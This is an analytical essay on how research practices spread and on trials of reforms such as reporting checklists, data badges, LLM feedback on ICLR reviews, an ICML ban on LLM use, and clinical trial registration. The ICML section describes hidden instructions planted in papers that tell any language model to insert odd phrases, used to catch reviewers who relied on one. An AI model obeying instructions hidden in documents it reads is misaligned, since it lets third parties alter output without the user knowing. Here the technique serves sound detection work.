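Researchers pay more attention to people they know, but in the simplest threshold models everyone responds equally to everyone else. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has. Suppose 48 of 100 people have joined, which isn't enough. If he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those have joined, and a friend's example counts for twice a stranger's, then it seems to him that 63 out of 120 have joined, and he joins too.

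The same effect could split a field. In a hypothetical field of 600 university researchers and 400 company researchers, everyone adopts a practice once 25 percent of the people they watch have done so. If they watch the whole field, 250 adopters are enough for the practice to spread to everyone. If they watch only their own sector, 150 adopters at universities are enough for it to spread to all 600 researchers there, but it doesn't spread to companies. Reformers may therefore get further by concentrating on one community, but they could mistake success there for success across the field, because overall adoption would be 60 percent even though no company researchers had adopted the practice.

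People who move between the sectors could carry a practice with them. Their departure could also weaken it where they came from, since a community that loses too many adopters may fall back below its tipping point.

Company researchers' thresholds hardly matter for some decisions, such as whether to delay a product or publish a method, because an executive makes them. The relevant group may then be five companies instead of 400 researchers. One company is 20 percent of that group, and an estimate based on large, anonymous groups is little help in predicting what the others will do. Colleagues' approval probably also matters less to an executive than to a doctoral student, and competition may mean that a company gains a lot by not complying.

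The reforms that worked best in simulated science also depend on funders. University researchers need grants, so a funder that rewards rigor can affect which laboratories survive. The richest AI companies pay for their own research, so a research council can't change their methods by changing its grant rules. Customers, investors or governments would have to reward careful work instead. Azoulay and colleagues likewise doubt that their findings carry over to industrial research. They expect insiders to take over from a departed star where the work needs scarce and expensive equipment, because insiders already have access to it.

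## Randomized trials of attempts to change researchers' habits

Reformers have proposed many ways to make research more reliable but have rarely tested them by experiment. Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025), in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, searched for every study of whether such a reform had worked. They screened 36,063 records from before late August 2023 and kept 86 articles containing 105 studies. Nearly half of these studies looked at a policy of a journal, funder or government agency, such as a data-sharing rule.

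Only 15 of the 105 studies measured reproducibility or replicability directly, for example by rerunning a paper's analysis. Thirty had no comparison at all. Only five or six were randomized trials. (The review's table lists five and its text six, perhaps because one trial randomized sections of a manuscript instead of whole manuscripts or people.)

In 60 of the 105 studies, the investigators concluded that the reform had helped, and in only one that it had done harm. Dudda and colleagues suspect that selective publication and generous interpretation partly explain this imbalance, though they add that a reform such as a reporting checklist is unlikely to make papers worse. The randomized trials have been less encouraging.

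### Why a data-sharing statement is weak evidence

The remaining studies measured proxies for reproducibility, which are easier to observe and should go along with it, some more closely than others. Of 26 studies on data sharing, ten looked for the data in a public repository, 12 asked the authors for the data, and four only checked whether the paper had a statement about data. Such a statement shows formal compliance, but the data may not be available.

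Even real data may not be enough to reproduce an article's results. *Incentivising research data sharing*, another review, describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 psychology articles that had earned a badge for open data. The team reproduced nine articles' numbers without help and six more with the authors' help. They could not fully reproduce the other ten, mostly because the articles didn't explain the analysis clearly.

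Suppose a reform raises the share of papers with open data from 10 to 30 percent, and the new datasets are as usable as the existing ones. The share of papers whose numbers an outsider could reproduce without help would rise by only about 7 percentage points. Some of those findings would still fail to replicate with new data.

A proxy is more useful for detecting failure than success. For example, if a reform doesn't get authors to post their data, it can't help anyone rerun their analyses from posted data.

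### Checklists, badges and reminders

Medical and biological journals often ask authors to follow reporting guidelines, which list what a paper on a given kind of study should include. The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, cover experiments on live animals. A paper that follows them states, for example, whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random and how they chose the number of animals. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but their endorsement had little effect on papers.

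In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested a firmer approach at the online journal *PLOS ONE*. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted between March and June 2015 into two groups. Authors in one group were told by email that before their paper could go to review, they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, listing the page where they reported each item. The journal handled the other manuscripts as usual, and nobody involved in reviewing the papers knew about the trial. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors scored them without knowing which group they came from.

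Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with a completed checklist, but no paper in either group reported all the relevant items in the guidelines. The median paper in the checklist group covered 39.5 percent of those items, compared with 36.8 percent in the other group. Of the 38 items, only the description of the animals' living conditions clearly improved, rising from 52 to 74 percent of papers. The checklist also added three days to the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office.

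Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts, so authors could complete the form without changing the paper. The trial's main test, full compliance with all 38 items, was also so strict that it could have missed a useful improvement. With the checklist, 42 percent of papers stated whether the animals had been randomly assigned, compared with 29 percent without it. The difference may be real, but Hair and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. A checklist introduced when the paper is already finished also can't change how the experiment was run.

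Rewards did no better in the only trial of them that Dudda and colleagues found. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a trial that recruited researchers with 160 papers under review at that medical journal. The team emailed all of them about data sharing and offered a random half a badge on the published article if they posted their data. After dropping rejected papers and a few others, the team had 57 papers in the badge group and 54 in the other. Researchers shared their data for two papers in each group.

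With so few cases, the result is compatible with badges having either a useful or a harmful effect. The researchers had wanted 171 papers per group, but recruitment was slow. The trial is evidence against a very large effect, like the one some people had inferred from *Psychological Science*. Data sharing there rose from 1.5 to 39 percent after the journal introduced badges along with four other measures. With a similar increase at *BMJ Open*, the badge group would have shared about 20 datasets instead of two.

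Another approach is to enlist the reviewers. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials with medical journals. For a random half of the manuscripts, reviewers got an email asking them to check for the ten most important items that authors tend to leave out. The first trial covered reports of clinical trials at seven journals. In the 243 reports that were eventually published, authors adequately reported 69.3 percent of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6 percent without it. The second trial covered 178 published plans for clinical trials, and the figures were 46.1 and 45.6 percent.

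These trials were large enough to show that the reminder helped little, if at all. The likely range for its effect was from −3 to 8 percentage points in the first trial and from −5 to 6 in the second. A ten-item list is far shorter than the ARRIVE checklist, so length can't be the only reason that such lists fail.

Users had told the UK EQUATOR Centre, which promotes reporting guidelines, that checklists were little help while they were writing, so the centre built the checklist items into manuscript templates. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, compared authors who received a template with authors who were only told which guideline to use. They found no reliable evidence that the templates made reporting more complete.

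### An expert who read the manuscript

An editorial intervention had a clear effect in one small trial. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, took 24 reports of clinical trials under review at *BMJ Open*, all submitted with a completed checklist. For 12 chosen at random, David Blanco, a doctoral student who had studied reporting guidelines for two years, checked the manuscript itself for eight essential items, wrote down exactly what was missing and gave examples of adequate wording. For instance, he asked authors who had only called their trial "double-blind" to state who hadn't known which treatment the patients got. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the reviews.

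The revised manuscripts in this group adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 in the other group. After adjusting for how complete the manuscripts were before revision, the difference was 1.4 items, with a likely range of 0.3 to 2.6. The journal had rejected three papers in each group before revision, so the researchers estimated scores for those. One person did all the checking, and others might do it less well.

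Checking took him 87 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, checking the 30,709 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 would take about 44,500 hours, roughly a quarter of the estimated time spent reviewing them. A conference would have to find experts to do the checking, and it already struggles to find reviewers.

### Automated feedback at ICLR

Software could make individual feedback much cheaper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this at ICLR 2025, with feedback on reviews instead of papers. A system of five language models read a review and the corresponding paper, and checked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two models drafted suggestions, a third combined them, a fourth removed those that were wrong or petty, and a fifth formatted them. The feedback on each review cost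 about 50 cents and took a minute.

The suggestions, which authors couldn't see, appeared an hour after a reviewer submitted the review. The reviewer was free to ignore them. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's language model. The system pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Of these, 18,946 received it, while the rest either needed none or had suggestions that failed automatic quality checks. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. The 26.6 percent figure excludes the selected reviews that got no feedback. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the share for the whole selected group would be 22 percent, so the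 suggestions clearly led people to edit their reviews.

It is less clear how much the reviews improved. Being selected for feedback added an average of 14 words to a review. Among reviewers who revised after feedback, the increase was 80 words, but they chose to revise and may already have been more diligent, so 14 is the better estimate of the system's effect. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, but all these pairs came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions. People also tend to overrate long reviews. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text.

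Authors' replies to the selected reviews were 6 percent longer, possibly because the reviews gave them more to respond to. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. The trial covered only one conference, so it can't show whether reviewers changed their habits and wrote better first drafts afterward.

### A ban at ICML

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned one of two rules to 1,920 ICML 2026 reviewers who had said they would accept either. One rule banned any use of language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work.

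They then ran 500 reviews from each group through a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 48 percent of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 percent of those under the looser rule. So the ban changed what some reviewers did, but about half the reviews under it still showed signs of AI.

Other measures of compliance produced very different estimates. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The conference had also hidden instructions in the papers telling any language model to insert two odd phrases into its output, and these phrases appeared in about 1.5 percent of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. Each method has weaknesses. Detectors make mistakes, especially with text that a person wrote and a model polished. Fewer than a tenth of those eligible answered the survey, which excluded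 anyone already caught. The hidden instructions could expose only reviewers who gave the paper to a model and left the phrases in.

ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers it caught this way. But every reviewer under the ban faced the same threat of rejection, so the trial can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the rule.

The ban had almost no effect on which papers got in. In a second part of the trial, Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors allowed the looser rule and assigned a random tenth of them to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of that tenth and 26.5 percent of the rest. This result doesn't support using a ban to improve decisions, although a conference might also want one to keep manuscripts confidential or to make sure reviewers think for themselves.

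### What seems to matter

| Trial | What people received | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | General checklist | At submission | 1 of 38 items improved |
| Rowhani-Farid and colleagues | Offer of a badge | During review | None seen, but few cases |
| Speich and colleagues | General reminder | When reviewers agreed to review | Little or none |
| Struthers and colleagues | Template for the type of study | While writing | No reliable evidence of one |
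| Blanco and colleagues | Requests about their own manuscript | With the editor's decision | 1.4 more items out of 8 |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Suggestions about their own review | An hour after submitting it | More revisions, slightly longer reviews |
| Kim and colleagues | A ban, with penalties | Before reviewing | Less AI use, same decisions |

General advice did little in these trials, but people responded to specific comments on their own work. A plausible reason is that authors given a checklist still have to find the faults themselves. However, only two trials tested specific comments, and one of them had only 24 manuscripts. The trials also measured different outcomes, and it is easier to get someone to edit a review than to report every item in a guideline.

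Saving people effort probably helps, but the templates were also meant to save effort. The evidence on timing is just as weak. Blanco's requests arrived when authors had to revise anyway and wanted to please an editor. At ICLR, reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise than those who finished near the deadline, perhaps because they had time left or because organized people are more conscientious. None of these trials offered the same help at different times to see which time worked best.

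Enforcement is the most important gap. The failure of the unchecked ARRIVE checklist suggests that someone needs to check compliance, and Hair and colleagues agree. Blanco's trial supports this view. All 24 manuscripts came with a completed checklist, and the 12 that he checked ended up more complete than the rest. But he also told authors what to add, so we can't tell from the trial whether they responded to the scrutiny or the help. The ICLR reviewers revised without pressure, which suggests that help can sometimes be enough. A journal could separate the two effects by checking every manuscript, sending a random half of the authors specific requests, and telling the others only that their paper doesn't yet meet the guideline.

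### What these trials can't detect

Most of these trials did nothing to change what people expected of their colleagues. The *PLOS ONE* authors who filled in a checklist did not know whether anyone else had. An author offered a badge had no reason to think colleagues now expected open data.

Granovetter's crowd shows how misleading that can be. In the version that stalls, one of 100 people acts unprompted, two others will act once they see two people acting, and the rest need to see more. Suppose a reform makes each person willing to act after seeing one fewer. Applied to everyone, it starts a chain reaction and all 100 act. If a trial applies it to ten people chosen at random, then about four times in five the ten include neither of the two people who needed to see two others acting, and nothing changes. Otherwise the chain reaction starts and spreads to the untreated people too. In both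 cases the treated and untreated groups end up behaving alike, so the trial finds no effect, even though everyone would act if the reform were applied to the whole crowd.

Another problem is that these trials followed a manuscript or a review for months at most, whereas the speech researchers who resented DARPA's tests came to rely on them over several years. A requirement that changes little in its first year might do more once students have trained under it, or less as people learn to fill in the form without thinking.

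To study norms, researchers could randomize whole communities, such as journals, instead of individuals and follow them for years. In *Feasibility of an Audit and Feedback Intervention to Facilitate Journal Policy Change*, Hansford, Cashin and colleagues (2022) graded the openness policies of 38 sports science journals and sent most of the editors a letter about their journal's score. The average score was 2 out of 27. Each letter took about half an hour, and 17 editors acknowledged receiving one. The study tested only whether this was practical, not whether any journal changed its policy. A larger version could send letters to a random half of several hundred journals and then compare the papers published by the two groups.

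Machine learning has only three main conferences, too few to randomize. A conference could instead introduce a new rule in randomly chosen subject areas a few years before the rest. Subject areas would be reasonable units to randomize, since preprint habits differed much more between areas of computing than between conferences in the same area. But many researchers work in more than one area and would carry the new practice into areas without the rule, which would make the rule look less effective than it was.

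## Before and after reform in psychology and medicine

In 2011 a leading psychology journal published a paper by Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist, describing nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Few colleagues believed the result, but Bem had used the field's ordinary methods, so they had to ask what else those methods could seem to prove.

The same year, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn explained how honest researchers could find effects that weren't there. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if its p value is below .05. The p value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there is no real effect, so a researcher who tests a false idea once has a 5 percent chance of seeming to confirm it. If she measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one is significant, the chance rises to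 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). Psychologists call this p-hacking. *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science* (Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2022) collects surveys in which 25 to 62 percent of researchers admitted to a similar practice, selectively reporting the studies that "worked".

Methodologists had complained about weak studies and selective reporting for decades. Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues think these complaints had little effect until researchers demonstrated the consequences. Nosek organized the best-known demonstration, in which a large team repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent journals. The team reported in 2015 that only 36 percent of the replications produced statistically significant results, compared with nearly all of the original studies.

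### The reformers' tools

Nosek had co-founded the Center for Open Science in 2013. It runs the Open Science Framework, a free website where researchers can store data and preregister studies, which means publicly recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results. Preregistration lets readers see which outcome a researcher had planned to report, even if the researcher went on to try five.

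In 2012 the psychologist Chris Chambers proposed a stronger version, the Registered Report. Reviewers judge the question and methods before researchers collect any data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. Researchers then have much less to gain from p-hacking. By 2023 more than 300 journals offered this format, according to Thibault and colleagues.

Reformers also asked for larger samples and open data. Some journals put badges on articles that shared data, to make the practice visible. However, a randomized trial at *BMJ Open* found no evidence that badges increased data sharing.

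Nosek and colleagues describe the center's strategy in five steps. Reformers first make a new practice possible by building the tools, and then make it easy. Early users influence their peers and help make it the norm. Journals, funders and employers then reward it, and finally require it. The sequence draws on Everett Rogers's account of how new technologies spread from enthusiasts to the majority. Nosek and colleagues consider each step necessary but none sufficient. They expect that a requirement without good tools or support from researchers would feel like a bureaucratic burden and probably fail.

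The sequence is plausible, but nobody has tested it against another order. The order was different in speech recognition, where DARPA started with funding and researchers came to value the tests later.

### What psychologists say and what their papers contain

In seven surveys of psychologists and other social scientists, between 27 and 60 percent said they had shared data, and between 27 and 57 percent said they had preregistered a study. An audit of psychology articles from 2014 to 2017 found that only 2 percent had shared data and 3 percent were preregistered.

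The surveys and the audit could both be accurate. The surveys mostly asked whether researchers had ever used these practices, while the audit counted articles. If 40 percent of researchers preregistered one of their last ten studies and the rest preregistered none, only 4 percent of those studies were preregistered. Preregistered studies also take time to reach print, and researchers who favor openness may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

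The practice has spread since then, but slowly and unevenly. In 2019, 35 percent of the faculty in 69 psychology departments had accounts on the Open Science Framework. The figure was 57 percent in social psychology, where many of the famous failures had occurred, and 19 percent in clinical psychology. In 2023, Thibault and colleagues estimated that around 10 percent or fewer of psychology articles had a preregistration.

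Many preregistrations are also too vague to constrain the researchers who write them. Thibault and colleagues cite a study in which two researchers read the same preregistrations and counted the hypotheses in each. They agreed on the number only 14 percent of the time. Readers can't check whether a paper left out any planned hypotheses if they don't know how many were planned.

Psychologists themselves report more change. Clearer Thinking, an organization that repeats recent psychology studies, surveyed 210 psychologists and trainees. Of the 115 who had done research in the past decade, 88 percent said they had changed their methods to make their work more reliable, most often by preregistering. But Clearer Thinking had emailed more than 2,500 academics and advertised the survey, so people interested in reform were probably overrepresented.

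### Stronger results in 240,000 articles

Surveys and audits measure whether researchers adopted the reformers' tools. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) looks instead for changes in the results. Bogdan used a program to extract the p values from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024, then calculated what share of each article's significant results were weak, with a p value from .01 up to .05.

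Results with weak statistical evidence are less likely to replicate. In an earlier set of 103 replications, 74 percent of findings with an original p value of .005 or lower replicated, compared with 28 percent of those with p values between .005 and .05. P-hacking tends to produce weak results, because a researcher who keeps trying analyses until the p value falls below .05 will usually stop at a value just under it.

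Before 2012, 32 percent of significant results in psychology were weak. By 2024 the figure had fallen to about 26 percent, with declines in every branch of the field.

Bogdan points out that 26 percent is about what one would expect if every study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the usual target for statistical power. Suppose researchers repeat the same study many times, and its test statistic follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The statistic must exceed 1.96 for p to be below .05, and 2.58 for p to be below .01. With 80 percent power, the curve is centered on 2.80, so 80 percent of it lies above 1.96 and about 59 percent lies above 2.58. Out of 100 repetitions, about 80 would be significant, and 21 of those 80, or 26 percent, would be weak, with p between .01 and .05.

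The same calculation works for other levels of power.

| Power of the study | Share of its significant results that are weak |
|---|---|
| No real effect to detect | 80% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 73% | 32% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 3% |

Psychology's power would have risen from about 73 to 80 percent if all studies were alike, but they aren't, and the average can hide a lot of poor work. For example, if half the significant results came from tests with 99 percent power and half from tests with 50 percent power, about 25 percent would be weak. Articles in the study contained 17 p values on average, and many of these presumably concern side issues or effects nobody doubted. Bogdan also used each article's share of weak results to predict whether it would replicate. The prediction was right for 64 percent of 113 replications, so the measure is informative about a whole field but not much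 use for judging one paper.

Larger samples probably explain much of the improvement. Bogdan's summary for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, reports that the median sample in social psychology was 80 to 100 people in the decade to 2014 and then grew to about 250. Samples in other branches grew by 50 to 100 percent.

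Reformers had asked for larger samples, but online recruitment had also made them much cheaper. Sample sizes began growing faster around 2015, when both influences were strong, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, psychologists changed most where the change had become cheap and any reviewer could see it. Preregistration takes extra work for every study, and a reviewer has to read the plan closely to know whether it is meaningful.

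Rewards may also have shifted toward stronger results. Top journals used to publish somewhat weaker results than other journals, but now they publish stronger ones. Among articles published since 2020, those with few weak results get 22 percent more citations than those with mostly weak results. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, in which careless laboratories always outcompete careful ones.

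Top-ranked universities don't fit this pattern. The share of weak results tends to be about 3.5 percentage points higher for researchers at the top-ranked university than for those at the university ranked 1,000th, a gap more than half the size of the whole field's improvement. About two-thirds of the link between rank and weak results disappears once Bogdan accounts for the words in the articles, which indicate their topics and methods. Leading universities do more research on patients, hormones and behavior over several days, where each participant is expensive. Some of this work may be more valuable than an online questionnaire with a thousand respondents, so a hiring committee that rewarded only strong p values could make psychology worse.

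### Do newer findings replicate?

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues report repeating the tests behind claims in 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of that research was done before the reforms took hold. DARPA, the agency behind the speech recognition contests, funded the replications through a project called SCORE.

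By the usual standard of a significant result in the same direction as the original, 49.3 percent of the papers replicated. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Twelve other ways of defining success gave replication rates from 29 to 75 percent.

Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend by year of publication. This is little evidence that reform failed, because reform had barely begun to affect most of these papers. Researchers had often collected the data years before publication, and even near the end of the period only about 3 percent of psychology articles were preregistered. Only 58 of the 164 papers were in psychology, and the rest came from economics, business, education, political science and sociology.

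The sample was also too small to detect a modest improvement. If the papers were spread evenly over the ten years, each half would have 82. With a success rate near 50 percent, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a rise from 45 to 55 percent could easily have gone unnoticed. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) says research from after the reforms might do better.

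A little evidence suggests that it does. Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* describes replications of 12 studies from 11 recent papers, chosen at random. Ten of the 12 completely or mostly replicated. The psychologists in its survey had guessed that 55 percent of such studies would. With so few cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 95 percent. The papers also came only from leading journals, whereas SCORE sampled more widely, so some of the difference may not be due to when the papers were published.

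Seven of the 12 studies were preregistered, but only two followed their plans without undisclosed changes. Two others departed from their plans in major ways. Clearer Thinking saw no clear case of p-hacking in any of the 12. It was more worried about papers that exaggerated the importance of a real finding. Preregistration does little to prevent this, since a researcher can follow a plan exactly and still claim too much.

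Registered Reports have produced a more striking difference. Nosek and colleagues note that they contain far more null results than ordinary articles. Anne Scheel and two colleagues found that the first hypothesis was reported as supported in 96 percent of 152 ordinary psychology articles but in only 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports.

Psychologists can't really be right about almost every hypothesis they test, so 44 percent is easier to believe than 96. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of Registered Reports alone, because authors choose whether to use the format, and many used it to replicate findings they already doubted. More null results in print also don't prove that the positive ones are more reliable. When Nosek and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had tested whether findings from Registered Reports replicate more often than others.

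### The paper that claimed success

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study that seemed to fill this gap. Four laboratories had run new, preregistered experiments with large samples and then repeated one another's. The replications found effects 97 percent as large as the originals. The Center for Open Science, whose director co-wrote the paper, announced it under the headline "The reforms are working".

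Bak-Coleman and Devezer disputed this in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. They found that the laboratories had planned the project to answer a different question, whether investigating an effect somehow makes it weaker. The laboratories had not preregistered the analyses of replicability, although their paper said they had. They had apparently switched questions, which preregistration is supposed to expose.

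The design was also unsuited to the claim. All four laboratories used the recommended practices, so the study had no comparison group without them. Perhaps the laboratories had chosen effects that were easy to reproduce. Nosek and colleagues had themselves said of an earlier version that the study gave no causal evidence for any specific practice.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The notice cites a "lack of transparency and misstatement of the hypotheses" and the selection of measures by people who already knew the data. Jessica concluded that open practices don't turn weak studies into solid science, and she now doubts other research that promotes them. She notes that reviewers had complained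 years earlier about missing details of the pilot studies.

The retraction removes what looked like the most direct evidence for the reforms, but it doesn't show that they fail. Critics could prove that the research question had changed partly because the project's plans and files were on the Open Science Framework. Nobody outside the team could have known about such a change in an ordinary paper from 2005.

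### Registering clinical trials

Medicine had already tried preregistration on a much larger scale and made it compulsory. A drug company can harm patients by publishing only the favorable results of a trial. The painkiller rofecoxib, for example, stayed on sale until 2004, although researchers had linked it to heart attacks in a trial as early as 2000. The main publication from that trial left out findings about the heart.

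The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, in 2000. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that from 2005 its members would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. A 2007 law required registration for many US trials of drugs and medical devices. Medicine thus moved almost directly from the first of Nosek's steps, making registration possible, to the last, requiring it.

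*Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) combined 40 studies that had checked 8,773 published trials in total. The estimated share of trials that were registered rose from 25 percent in 2005 to 52 percent in 2015. But in the studies that checked dates, researchers had registered only 20 percent of trials in advance. About two-thirds of registrations were late.

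A late registration passes a check that only looks for a registration number, but it may be useless against selective reporting, because a researcher who already knows the results can register whichever outcome came out best. In terms of the four levels of change, formal compliance doubled while most researchers still didn't do what the editors had asked. The share of trials registered in advance did rise, from about 3 percent of those published in 2009 to 21 percent in 2013, partly because many of the earlier trials had started before the rule existed.

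Even when researchers register a trial in advance, they may report different outcomes in the paper. Thibault and colleagues cite a review which found that about a third of trials published at least one main outcome that differed from the registered one, and that researchers rarely disclosed the difference.

### Fewer successful heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence that registration matters. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 on had been registered before publication, and only two (8 percent) found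 a significant benefit on their main outcome.

In 12 of the newer trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome afterward, about half the newer trials might have reported success, much like the older ones.

Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations for the drop. The newer trials compared treatments with placebos about as often as the older ones did, so tougher comparisons with existing drugs don't explain it. Industry involvement was common in the newer trials and should, if anything, have produced more favorable results. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the drop.

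In their list of trials, the share that found a benefit fell even among those that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 older trials to 1 of 21 newer ones. The older trials' greater use of indirect measures, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, therefore doesn't explain the drop. Sixteen of the 30 older trials used such measures, compared with four of the 25 newer ones, and it is usually easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent a death.

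A bigger problem is that 18 of the 25 newer trials had started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so the register can't have influenced their original plans. Many of them must have registered partway through. Something else may have made researchers stricter about naming a main outcome, such as the reporting standards that medical journals adopted from 1996.

A better test compares registered and unregistered trials of the same treatment. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, did this with 322 trials from 67 medical reviews. Treatments tended to look better in trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. If the trials registered in advance found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20 percent, the others would typically find a cut of about 35 percent. But the likely range for this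 difference just includes zero. The unregistered trials were also smaller, and small trials often report larger effects for reasons unrelated to registration.

*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* examined 169 acupuncture trials and found no clear difference between registered and unregistered ones. The main result was significant in 53 percent of the registered trials and 56 percent of the unregistered ones.

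Registration probably reduces exaggerated claims, since it removes an obvious way to make them and the comparison by Dechartres and colleagues suggests that it does. But the effect is likely to be much smaller than the fall from 57 to 8 percent.

### Promises to share data

Journals have been less strict about data sharing than about registration. Many require authors to state whether their data are available, but not to share them. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues tested such statements by requesting the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. About 7 percent of these authors sent the data. The others declined, never replied, or replied without sending anything.

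An author loses nothing by promising to share data on request. The promise satisfies the journal at publication, and a request may never come. If one does, the author may have changed jobs, lost the files or discovered that the patients never consented to sharing. Depositing the data in a public archive before publication avoids most of these problems, because the editor can check that the files are there.

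Researchers in the SCORE project looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them for 24 percent. They tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers by repeating the original analysis. When the authors had shared both data and code, the results matched precisely for 77 percent of papers. When the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, such as a census, the results matched precisely for 11 percent. Careful authors may be more willing to share, so sharing may not explain the whole gap. But some of the failures came from missing information that the original authors could have supplied.

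### Can journals require a better culture?

A firm rule can quickly change what authors do. After the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* began requiring authors to make their data public before publication, the share of its articles with available data rose from 8.6 to 87.4 percent (Warmenhoven, Menaspà and colleagues, 2025, in *Sports Metaresearch*). At a similar journal, the share rose only from 0 to 1.7 percent over the same period.

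Michèle Nuijten and colleagues, who did the original study, chose the two journals because their policies differed, so the second journal gives a rough idea of what happens without such a requirement. Warmenhoven and colleagues instead present it as a case where a policy failed. Two journals are a very small sample, and their authors may also have differed. Still, no voluntary campaign in psychology has come close to an increase of nearly 80 percentage points.

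Nuijten's team had hoped that open data would also reduce statistical errors in articles, because authors would expect others to check their work, but the team found no such link. The policy had changed practice without visibly reducing errors, though other researchers could now at least look for them.

In 2004 Fiona Fidler, who later helped lead SCORE, warned psychologists not to expect too much from editors. She and her colleagues had studied an earlier campaign in medicine. In the 1980s Kenneth Rothman, an editor at the *American Journal of Public Health*, told authors to stop relying on p values and instead report confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible sizes for an effect. He wanted researchers to think about how large an effect was, not just whether it existed.

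Rothman changed what authors reported. The share of articles that relied only on p values fell from 63 to 5 percent, and the share with confidence intervals rose from 10 to 54 percent. But authors went on reasoning as before, and very few mentioned the intervals when they discussed what their results meant. Fidler and her colleagues concluded that editorial policy alone could not reform statistics.

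Her conclusion applies best to rules about judgment. An editor can see whether a paper contains an interval, but can't make the author think about it. A rule that authors deposit their data can work even if they resent it, because the files are just as useful to others. Registration is somewhere in between. Indifferent researchers who name one main outcome in advance still give readers something to check, provided they name it clearly and someone compares it with the paper.

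Mandates have often failed at this last step. The journal editors could have enforced their rule by comparing two dates, yet many journals published trials that had been registered late. US law also requires results to be posted for many trials, a requirement that took full effect for trials due to report after January 2018. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* tracks compliance because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, doesn't do so publicly. Thibault and colleagues write that most trials are now registered and have their results reported, and they credit advocacy and outside monitoring as well as the rules. The FDA does sometimes act. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex for failing to report trial results (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over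 lack of trial data*).

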